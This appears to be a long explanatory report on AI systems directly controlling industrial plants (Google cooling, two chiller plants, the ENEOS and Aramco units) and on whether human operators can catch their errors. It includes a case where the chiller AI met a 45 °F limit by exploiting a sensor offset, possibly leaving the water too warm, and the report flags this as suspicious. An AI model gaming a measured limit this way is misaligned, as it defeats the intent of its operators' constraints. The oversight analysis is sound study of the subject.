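deflection = F · L³ / (3 · E · I)

where F is the sideways force, L the free length, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of the rod's thickness. A carbide cutter 10 mm thick that sticks out 80 mm bends by about 0.12 mm under a force of 200 newtons. That alone exceeds the 0.1 mm tolerance in the *MillBill* tests. If plastic needs a tenth of the force, the cutter bends by 0.012 mm and the test piece looks perfect. Halving the free length reduces the bending to an eighth.

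Chatter, a vibration during cutting, is harder to predict. Each tooth cuts into the ripples left by the one before, so the chip varies in thickness, which changes the cutting force and can make the vibration grow. Whether this happens depends on the spindle speed, the depth of cut and the stiffness of the tool, part and clamps. Poor clamping can also let the part slip or fly out even when every line of the program is correct, so checking the program cannot reveal this risk.

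Machinists can leave extra metal on the first real part so that a small error does not ruin it. They set the offset to keep the cutter, say, 0.3 mm away from the final surface, measure the result, correct the offset and then take the last pass. If the tool was 0.1 mm too low, 0.2 mm of metal remains and the part can be saved. The extra metal does not protect against an error in the final pass or a collision.

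### What the machine-tool standards cover

ISO 16090-1, *Machine tools safety* (2022), covers milling machines and machining centres. It addresses impact tests for guards, speed limits, clamping, power failure and vertical axes that could fall. ISO marked it for revision in July 2026. The published standard for lathes is ISO 23125, *Machine tools* (2015), and its successor is the draft that covers the different kinds of stop.

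The draft for lathes defines four main operating modes:

- In manual mode, the operator controls the machine without a stored program.
- In automatic mode, the program runs until it ends or the operator stops it.
- In setting mode, the operator prepares the machine for the job.
- An optional mode allows temporary work with the guards open and reduced functions.

The milling standard has a similar mode for work under restricted conditions. Since 2022, it has required an enabling device in every case, a switch that the operator must hold for the machine to move. The previous edition allowed exceptions. The rule matters for AI-edited programs because someone may want to watch the first cut closely with a guard open.

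These standards are written mainly for manufacturers, who also use such standards to comply with EU machinery law. The standards are meant to protect people. A strong guard can contain a broken cutter, whoever wrote the program. The part and the spindle behind the guard can still be ruined, so the program also has to pass the shop's own tests.

### Changing feed and speed during production

Once the program works, an AI may be given limited authority to adjust the feed rate and spindle speed while the tool path stays fixed. Separate limits on the two values are not enough. If the AI may change each by 20%, it can raise the feed to 120% and lower the speed to 80%. Each tooth then removes 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times the intended amount of material, so the controller must also limit the feed per tooth. It also needs a fallback, such as the programmed values, though returning to them mid-cut does not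 remove marks already on the surface.

Changing the spindle speed can stop chatter, but stable and unstable speeds often alternate, so changing it further in the same direction can bring the chatter back. There is little evidence for learned control here. The Cluj team's literature review describes a controller by Moreira and colleagues that adjusted cutting parameters in real time. In tests on steel alloys, it reportedly produced near-perfect surfaces, but the review gives no figures. The review also reports that Zhang and colleagues cut costs by about 25% by adjusting parameters during machining.

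*Online Learning for Vibration Suppression in Physical Robot Interaction using Power Tools* (2025) reports a physical trial on wood. A robot arm held a drill with a polishing head and moved it 20 cm along a block in 16 seconds, while the controller learned the vibration and corrected for it 1,000 times a second. Over five runs for each method, the improved version visibly reduced the vibration compared with no suppression. A polishing head has no teeth that cut into the ripples left by earlier teeth, so the trial provides little evidence about chatter on a mill. A controller for milling would need its own trials in metal, starting with cuts that leave enough material to correct a mistake.

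## What happened when AI took control of working plants?

Cooling systems and distillation columns run day and night for months, whereas a milling trial may last minutes. A trial on one of these systems can therefore show how an AI performs as the weather and raw materials change and equipment wears. The two best-known cases are the cooling of Google's data centres and a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. In both, the AI first advised operators and then took direct control. The companies report large savings but publish few of the measurements behind them.

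### Google: from advice to direct control

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe an AI that recommended settings for this equipment. The team trained a group of neural networks on old readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. The networks predicted the power usage effectiveness (PUE) that would follow:

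PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by the computers

Two more groups of networks predicted the next hour's temperature and pressure, so the team could avoid recommendations that would break an operating limit.

The team tested the system on a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. On a day they chose as typical, PUE dropped sharply when the recommendations went on and jumped back when they went off. Evans and Gao report that the system cut cooling energy by 40% and the PUE overhead (the part above 1) by 15%. They call the 40% a maximum ("up to") in one place and a consistent result in another. Switching back and forth is a better test than comparing one year with the next, because the building and equipment stay the same, but the published graph covers only one day at one site.

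The whole building's energy use falls by much less than 40%. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, every 100 kWh for the computers requires 12 kWh for everything else. Cutting that overhead by 15% would save 1.8 kWh out of 112, or 1.6%.

Later coverage has also exaggerated the result. Data Centre Magazine (2026) presents the 40% as a result for Google's global fleet and the 15% as an improvement in PUE itself. A 15% improvement in PUE at the example site would bring it to 0.95, which is impossible because a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it.

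The operators learned from the AI's recommendations, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more machines can save energy. But carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the AI could achieve similar savings without manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed, which controlled cooling directly in several data centres.

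Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI receives new sensor readings. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The AI also calculates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the best actions against the operators' limits and sends them to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

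The second check still works if the cloud software has a fault or someone alters the command on the way, but not if both checks rely on the same faulty sensor. If the AI still breaks a limit, the system automatically and gradually switches to a neutral state. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the older rules then take over. Gamble and Gao also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used. They accepted smaller savings as a result and planned to widen the range later.

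Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later. These savings are in the energy needed per unit of cooling, compared with the sites' performance before AI control. They attribute the rise to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period.

The published curve could have risen for other reasons. It shows a trailing twelve-month average, although the AI had been in direct control for less than a year. If the average included earlier months, it would have risen as months of AI control replaced them, even if the AI never improved. The curve also starts in September 2017, so winter months entered the average as it rose, and one operator noticed that the AI had learned to use cold weather to make colder water. A comparison with past performance would also attribute the effects of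 new equipment or a change in computing load to the AI.

The 40% figure came from switching the system on and off at one site, while the later 30% figure compares several sites with their own past. The lower figure therefore does not mean that direct control did worse than advice.

### A stricter test in two other buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of a similar system. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tested the system on a university campus's chiller plant and on a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the AI chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, and the existing controllers worked towards them.

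At each decision, the program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each one over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. The ten predictions differed, and the program used their standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit, a combination stayed in the running only if

average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

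Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C). A combination with a predicted temperature of 44.2 °F and a standard deviation of 1.0 fails because the two add up to 45.2, while one with 44.5 and 0.3 passes at 44.8. The program also added the standard deviation to predicted energy use, so it would rank an option at 510 kW with a standard deviation of 10 (520 in total) ahead of one at 500 kW with a standard deviation of 40 (540 in total).

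In 5% of decisions, the program instead favoured promising combinations whose effects were uncertain, so that it could learn from the results. With 288 decisions in a full day, this meant about 14 small experiments.

These experiments were necessary because the old controller followed fixed rules and had kept many settings the same throughout the records. The first models learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and ignored the settings. Their predictions were accurate on the old data but useless for choosing an action, which is a real-plant example of shadow mode's missing-response problem.

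Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with a few dozen relationships that engineers knew, such as that running two chillers at low load is wasteful. They then selected the model's inputs by hand. Some relationships still did not appear, so they trained the model only on data collected while the AI was in control and left out about ten times as much data from the old controller.

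The team had no accurate simulator, so it had to test the AI in the buildings themselves. For three months at each site, the AI and the old controller alternated daily. The team excluded the first two hours after every handover and grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, so that it compared the two controllers only under similar conditions. It then weighted the result for each group by the time spent in those conditions. If the AI saved 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones, and 70% of the hours were mild, the overall saving would be 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12%.

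The AI saved about 9% at the university and 13% at the complex, and it kept to the limits on measurements about as often as the old controller. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the test, so the gain over an average plant's controller might be larger. But the tests took place in a season between warm and cool weather, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, perhaps because the machines were then near full capacity, which left it fewer choices.

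Writing down the limits was surprisingly hard because the building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, and some of them conflicted. At times the limits left the AI no permitted action, and it had to hand control back to the old controller. If the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, it automatically lost control until a person switched it back on. The old controller also took some useful actions that the new limits denied to the AI, so the team and Trane relaxed those limits.

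Luo and colleagues also withheld some decisions from the learned model. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore used rules to choose how many chillers to run. The order in which the chillers took turns had effects over several weeks, and the team left it out of the experiment.

Luo and colleagues should have been more suspicious of one of the AI's discoveries. The water had to meet a 45 °F limit, measured by a sensor on the shared supply pipe. That sensor read about 2 °F lower than the sensors inside the chillers, so the AI learned to save energy by setting a chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F at the pipe. The team presents this as a correction for poor calibration, but if the pipe sensor was the wrong one, the water was about 2 °F too warm. Recalibrating the chiller sensors later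 would also make the correction wrong until the model had learned from new data.

Researchers disagree about whether the system in Google's own data centres is reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) classifies it as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts only the tests in the two buildings, because it requires a public primary source that rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm resembles the one used in the data centres, which supports the first view. The economics survey also notes that the building tests were field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

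### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber at its plant in Yokkaichi. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The column gets its heat from steam and from other processes' waste heat, which costs almost nothing but varies. Changes in the column's liquid level can reduce the quality of the product. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

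Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that supplied the AI, is the source of most other accounts of the project. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall trying and failing to automate the valves with the distributed control system (DCS) and with advanced process control. Rain and snow were a particular problem because they changed the air temperature suddenly. The company chose this column because conventional control had not solved the problem, and it did not want to replace PID loops that already worked well.

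The AI uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. "Dynamic policy programming" means that the algorithm changes its control rule gradually. In simplified form,

new probability of a move ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value)

where the estimated value is the total reward expected after the move, and η determines how far one update can shift the rule. Suppose the algorithm is equally likely to open or close a valve slightly, and opening it turns out to be better by one unit. If η is 0.5, the probability of opening rises to 62% after one update and 73% after two. One misleading trial cannot overturn what the algorithm learned before.

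"Kernel" means that the algorithm estimates values from similar situations, so what it learns at a level of 60% also helps at 61%. "Factorial" means that it breaks a decision about several valves into smaller decisions. Five valves with ten positions each have 100,000 combinations, but only 50 individual positions.

These features are meant to reduce the number of trials. Koul (2022), in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, reports from a Yokogawa press conference that 30 trials were enough on a simulated plant. The developers then tried the method on a training rig with three water tanks before using it on a real column. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes a close relative of FKDPP as model-free, meaning it needs no equations of the plant. Such an algorithm still has to practise, and for the column this was done in a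 simulator.

The project began in August 2020. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built the simulator from the plant's design information and trained the AI in that simulator. They checked the AI against past records, including how it would have responded when problems occurred, and then against live data. They also asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the AI's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team went back to training.

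For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's proposals and typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS. At this advisory stage, the AI could propose only settings within the permitted operating range, according to a collection of industrial AI cases from FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster agency. Operators had been adjusting the valves only about four times an hour, so typing in the settings probably distorted the test less than it would have at a power-station boiler, where dozens of settings change frequently.

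The AI took direct control on 17 January 2022. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes that success required at least 30 days entirely under AI control before a scheduled shutdown. The run lasted 35 days, until maintenance began on 21 February. The AI made one adjustment every 15 minutes, replacing about 3,360 rounds of manual work. The companies report no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

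During the run, operators phoned one of the plant staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. The 35 days without a takeover therefore depended partly on what they were told. The plant was well protected if the AI failed. Rule-based limits restricted its actions, the existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation.

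After the shutdown, the field test continued for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the AI. According to Yokogawa (2023), AI control used 40% less steam than manual control. A footnote limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it is not a saving for the whole plant. Yokogawa gives no quantities of steam and does not explain how it allowed for changes in weather or production.

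Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the same AI ran throughout. In 2023 the company announced that "the same AI control model" could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. It later wrote that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and one of its subsidiaries, write in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) that the AI needed no retraining. If the version did change, the 35-day run and the following year tested different controllers, and the claim that one model coped with a modified plant loses its main support.

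By 2026, Control Global reported that the AI had run routinely for more than four years without model-related problems. It keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and plant staff want to reduce that to about 2%. ENEOS Materials pays for the steam and would lose money on spoiled butadiene, so its continued use of the AI is better evidence than the first 35 days, even without independent figures.

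### The cases side by side

| | Google's data centres | Two buildings | ENEOS Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI control | Cooling equipment | 12 settings of a chiller plant | Two valves on a distillation column |
| Time at each stage | Advice by 2016; direct control from about September 2017 | Less than a year of old records; three months of live tests at each site, on alternate days | 18 months from the start to the end of the 35-day run, including six months of advice; then about a year of further testing |
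| Limits | Confidence threshold; checks in the cloud and on site; narrow operating range | 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements | Rule-based limits on the AI's output |
| Fallback | Existing rules | Existing rule-based controller | Normal DCS operation, with operators setting the valves |
| Reported result | 40% less cooling energy with advice; savings of 12%, later about 30%, with direct control | 9% and 13% less energy | 40% less steam for holding the level |
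| Compared with | Advice switched off at one site; past performance for direct control | Retuned controller in similar conditions | Earlier manual operation |
| Reported by | Google and DeepMind | DeepMind, Google and Trane | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |

The smallest savings in the table come from the strictest comparison. This does not prove that the larger savings are exaggerated, because the plants were very different, as were the control methods that AI replaced. A retuned automatic controller probably leaves less room for improvement than operators who adjust two valves by hand every 15 minutes.

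The trials also tested different things. In the two buildings, control passed between the AI and the old controller almost every day, so the team learned a lot about handovers but little about long periods of uninterrupted AI control. ENEOS Materials has years of operation but has published no comparison in which the AI and the operators took turns. It also relies on people as the fallback, because conventional automation could not run the two valves, and they may be out of practice after several years of AI control.

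### Newer deployments

ENEOS Corporation, which belongs to the same group as ENEOS Materials, has a separate AI programme at its Kawasaki refinery with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. In December 2021, a month before the Yokkaichi run, Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) announced that the two companies' AI had run a butadiene extraction unit for two days. Control Global nevertheless repeats a claim that Yokkaichi was the first reported case of AI directly controlling outputs in a chemical plant. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement makes the narrower claim that 35 consecutive days is the record.

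After further tests, the Kawasaki AI began continuous operation in January 2023. ENEOS (2023) reports that the AI monitored 13 key operating values, such as temperature and pressure, and adjusted nine valves at once. In January 2024 the company extended the method to a crude oil distillation unit with 24 key values, 13 valves and up to 930 sensors, according to ENEOS (2024). The AI also controls this unit during switches between types of crude oil, which normally disturb the process. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular AI operation. The company reports better stability and efficiency than under manual control but gives no figures for the savings.

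This AI learns differently from FKDPP. FDMA described it during development as using supervised learning: it predicts product properties and flows from past data, then selects operating values that should improve them. It was also designed to give a warning when the plant enters conditions outside the training data. The developers wanted a low rate of missed warnings, because the AI would carry on as usual if it classified an unfamiliar condition as familiar.

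Yokogawa has applied its method to a larger process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP agents control the removal of acid gases. A liquid amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the natural gas, and steam then drives them out of the liquid. The companies announced in Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) that the agents control the process directly. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes three project phases, each of which extended the AI to more of the unit. Before the agents took control, engineers trained them on a simulator and assessed their reliability.

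Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity. These figures are provisional because a detailed evaluation was still under way. The three articles all repeat one company announcement, so they count as a single source.

Fadhili, unlike the column, tests how several agents work together when they control connected equipment. One agent's correction can become another's disturbance. For example, an agent that saves steam by regenerating the amine less thoroughly may force another to pump more amine. The agents therefore have to share an objective or coordinate their actions. The published savings cover the whole plant and do not show how well the agents handle such conflicts.

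Donepudi and colleagues describe a cheaper way to prepare new projects, which uses deep learning to build the simulator from two years of plant records. The finished AI runs on a separate station that exchanges data with the DCS. Such a simulator may be wrong about the effects of actions the operators never took, as the first cooling models were.

*First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) reports tests on a cyclotron, a circular particle accelerator, at a research facility in Switzerland. The AI adjusted the beam for several hours overnight to compensate for drift. No interlock tripped, but in one configuration beam losses rose gradually during the night. In two other configurations, with a higher reward threshold, losses stayed low. If the researchers had reported only the interlocks, all the runs would have looked equally good.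 Industry reports that mention only the absence of shutdowns or takeovers could hide similar differences.

### How reliable are the reported savings?

Nearly all the industrial figures come from companies that sell the AI or chose to install it. At ENEOS Materials, the team also won the President's Award for the project, and the Japanese government had subsidised the field test. The people who measured the results therefore had reasons to want good ones, though that doesn't make the results false. The cyclotron researchers also had an interest in success, but they published the test in which performance declined.

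Companies are also more likely to publicize successful trials than failed ones. Suppose ten plants try an AI controller and their energy savings are 25, 15, 12, 8, 5, 2, 0, −3, −6 and −8%. The average is 5%. If only the best three issue a press release, readers see an average of about 17%, although every published figure is correct. A company that abandons a trial has little reason to announce it, and its supplier has even less, so published cases cannot show how often such projects fail.

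Most of the published setbacks were temporary. Luo and colleagues report that they paused one experiment and that several problems interrupted AI control, including software bugs, conflicting limits and bad sensor data. They solved many of these problems during the trial, while the old controller kept the building cool. They cannot tell how much each remedy helped because they had no time to test them separately. In their graph, the savings grew during the trial, and they mention software fixes, more data and cooler weather as possible reasons.

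Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. A plant with a working fallback can switch at random between the AI and the fallback, in periods long enough for the process to settle, and publish the energy used per tonne of product. At Yokkaichi this would mean returning the valves to the operators for some weeks, which would use extra steam but also keep the operators in practice. Each plant could also report how often the AI lost control, why it did, and every change to the AI's version.

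The method is still hard to copy, despite the successes so far. Jang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning rarely reaches production in safety-critical plants because there are no sound criteria for approving it. Luo and colleagues point to the labour involved. No standard algorithm worked without major changes, many of which depended on cooling experts who knew the equipment. The team could reuse their checklist of data faults at the second building, but they conclude that large-scale use will be possible only if each new site needs much less engineering.

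## Can operators catch the AI's mistakes in time?

Like ENEOS Materials, many plants rely on operators to step in when the AI goes wrong, which can involve three different tasks. On the boiler's feed tank, an operator may have to judge a recommendation, such as opening the valve to 46%, before it takes effect. Once the AI acts alone, the operator has to notice that it is overfilling the tank, perhaps while busy with other equipment. The operator may then have to take over, which means finding the cause and bringing the level back by hand. An operator who would immediately reject an absurd valve setting as a recommendation can easily miss the same setting among hundreds of values on a screen.

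### What automation leaves to people

In the best-known account of the problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators with the rest. Operators then take over mainly when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily work that kept them skilled.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge warned that a skilled operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. If the level then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to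 get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching for rare faults is no easier. According to Bainbridge, after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making them write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If the tank starts to leak, the controller keeps the level at 60% by opening the valve further. Once the valve is fully open, the level suddenly falls.

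Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the AI's reasoning. The AI in the two cooled buildings compared up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes, and nobody could repeat that comparison by hand. Bainbridge concluded that people can judge only whether a computer's decisions seem acceptable. Her paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, so it does not show how often these problems occur.

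### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can erode people's ability to meaningfully control an AI.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system while a computer diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. When the computer gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the readings that would have exposed the mistake.

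Manzey and colleagues tested three kinds of aid on 56 engineering students. One only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the repair once the student agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but automation bias appeared with all three. Students had trouble returning to manual control only after using the aid that carried out the repair. In a second experiment, some people looked at a reading that contradicted the aid but did not take it in, so making operators open the right screen does not ensure that they check the advice.

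Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even very experienced people miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

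Operators can also become less careful about checking the AI over time. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's overreliance on an AI's recommendations grew the longer they used it, and was much worse in difficult decisions. A short advisory trial may therefore make operators look more careful than they will be a year later.

### When AI support helped

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23 in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. The first group had ordinary alarms, and the second had alarms filtered by importance. The third had the filtered alarms and procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI that detected faults early, explained the possible consequences and listed the steps to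 recover.

| Fault | Effect of filtering alarms | Effect of adding the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | No significant change | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, better outcomes |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | Fewer errors, longer survival without overheating | No clear improvement |

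The AI helped in the two easier scenarios, but it did not significantly change the share of people who failed in any of the three. The significance tests also do not show how many seconds it saved. In the hardest scenario, filtering the alarms helped more than adding the AI, though the group with filtered alarms had less accurate settings. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the groups with and without filtering, so one or two could look significant by chance. The evidence for fewer errors (p = 0.034) is therefore weaker than the evidence for longer survival (p = 0.002).

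*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator with 47 participants, some of whom may also be in the later study. People with the AI reacted faster and reported less workload, but their recovery results were about the same. The detailed results show that they were less aware of the situation, although the paper's summary claims an increase. The paper also cites a nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a decision aid cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

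Abbas and colleagues treated their AI's recommended values as optimal, so their experiment tested whether good advice helps. The life-support experiments tested whether people notice bad advice, and a plant needs both tests. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommends evaluating people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly.

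It is uncertain how far these results apply to professional operators. Students lack operators' knowledge of the plant, but they also have not spent years trusting the system. Even the human-factors guidance for nuclear control rooms draws much of its evidence from other fields, such as aviation, according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

### A time budget for the tank

Suppose the AI opens the feed valve too far while the tank is at 60%. The alarm sounds at 80%, and the safety system shuts the inlet at 95%. The operator should stop the rise before the level reaches 95%, because a shutdown interrupts the boiler's water supply. After the operator corrects the valve, the level takes five minutes to stop rising, as in the earlier switching calculation. In that time, it rises as much as it would in 150 seconds at full speed. The human response times below are assumptions.

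| Step | Level rises 2 points a minute | Level rises 3 points a minute |
|---|---|---|
| AI's mistake until alarm | 600 s | 400 s |
| Noticing the alarm | 30 s | 30 s |
| Diagnosis | 180 s | 180 s |
| Decision | 30 s | 30 s |
| Action | 30 s | 30 s |
| Plant response | 150 s | 150 s |
| **Total** | **1,020 s** | **820 s** |
| Time to 95% at full speed | 1,050 s | 700 s |
| Margin | 30 s to spare | 120 s too late |

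In the slower case, the level peaks at 94%. But if diagnosis takes four minutes instead of three, the operator acts 30 seconds too late. Engineers should therefore use the time a slow operator needs on a bad night rather than the average time.

Most of the available time passes before the alarm sounds. An alarm set at 70% would sound after 200 seconds in the faster case, turning the shortfall of 120 seconds into a margin of 80. However, an alarm set closer to the normal level also sounds more often when nothing is wrong. An alarm that compares inflow with outflow could detect the mistake much sooner, provided it doesn't use the AI's own sensors.

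No alarm setting gives a person enough time on a milling machine. A cutter moving at 1,200 mm a minute hits a clamp 30 mm away in 1.5 seconds. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. When failures develop more slowly but still leave less than several minutes, well-practised emergency actions can give operators time to diagnose the fault. If the plant can wait several minutes, people can shut it down by hand.

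### When is human approval a real barrier?

Requiring the operator's approval protects the plant only if the AI waits for an answer before acting and waiting is safe. If the operator is called away, a proposed change to the tank's setpoint can wait without harm. Delaying water to an almost empty boiler can be dangerous, so the fallback controller has to handle that case.

The operator also needs time to check each proposal. If a proper check takes three minutes, an AI that makes one proposal every 15 minutes takes up 20% of an operator's time. At one every five minutes, it takes up 60%, and the operator will probably start to approve proposals without reading them. An independent source of information matters as much, because an operator who reads the same stuck gauge as the AI will approve the resulting mistake.

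Even with enough time and information, operators will approve some of the AI's wrong proposals. If they did so as often as people did in the life-support experiments, between 21 and 75 of every 100 wrong proposals would reach the plant. Under the planning figure from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, one operator failure in ten, only ten would. The experiments are too artificial to give a rate for real plants, but they are a good reason to test the one-in-ten figure before assuming it.

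Some systems act unless the operator objects within a set time. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which people using such a system spent more time checking its diagnoses and were better at taking over when it failed. The cause is unclear because time pressure differed between the groups and practice had strong effects. Such systems still seem riskier than ones that wait for approval, because silence counts as consent and an operator in a real plant who is on the phone would miss the deadline.

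*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), also treats time as decisive. It describes autonomous systems whose output people could check in principle, but not within a reasonable time. In that case, either the AI must work properly or sturdier systems must limit the damage. For the tank, those sturdier systems are the runtime monitor and the independent shutdown.

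### Which remedies help?

Explanations can make people trust the AI's advice more, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was correct in 75% of cases. With a richer display, people followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Overall, they were right to accept or reject the advice in about 67% of cases instead of 62%, because most of the advice was good. If half of it had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right in about 56% of cases with either display.

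*Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that recommended moving left or right. People followed its wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time when its workings were visible and 51.3% when they were hidden. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that transparency helped people reject wrong recommendations.

Confidence displays have had less testing in control rooms. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) propose a screen that lists several possible diagnoses, with a confidence level and reasons for each. It also shows the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. The paper does not test the design on operators. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably outside their training conditions, where a confidence figure may be wrong too. The time left is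 probably safer to display, because engineers can calculate it separately from the diagnosis.

Limiting the number of alarms has better evidence behind it, since filtering helped when the simulated formaldehyde plant produced too many alarms at once. Filtering needs care, though, because it can also hide a critical alarm.

Training works best when it includes the kind of failure operators will face. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience faults that the automatic system had missed. They later paid more attention to faults without an alarm, but were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Operators should therefore practise with wrong recommendations as well as missing alarms, and do so in a simulator, because deliberate errors on the real plant would be dangerous and could destroy trust in the AI.

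To maintain operators' manual skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or on a simulator if that is impractical. Suppose the AI saves 10% of a plant's energy and operators switch it off for half an hour in each eight-hour shift. The saving would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, a small loss in exchange for operators who can take over when needed. But practice in calm conditions does not prepare them for emergencies such as a runaway reaction, so they still need a simulator for those.

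The case for manual practice rests mostly on Bainbridge's reasoning. The formaldehyde scenarios lasted at most 18 minutes, too short to measure how skills fade over years. A plant could measure this decline by timing operators on the same simulated takeover every few months, and could add practice when they become slower.

### Do operators add knowledge or only a signature?

Some specialists object to treating people mainly as a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that procedures and automation would seldom work without people's ability to vary what they do. Operators may know things that no sensor reports, such as that a fitter is working on a pipe.

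Others doubt that supervision is effective in practice. The three nuclear regulators warn that people may trust an AI so much that they effectively stop checking it. Pilots quoted in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* would not trust an AI blindly, but also refused to review every recommendation. Bainbridge cites a study that supports their reluctance. In it, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

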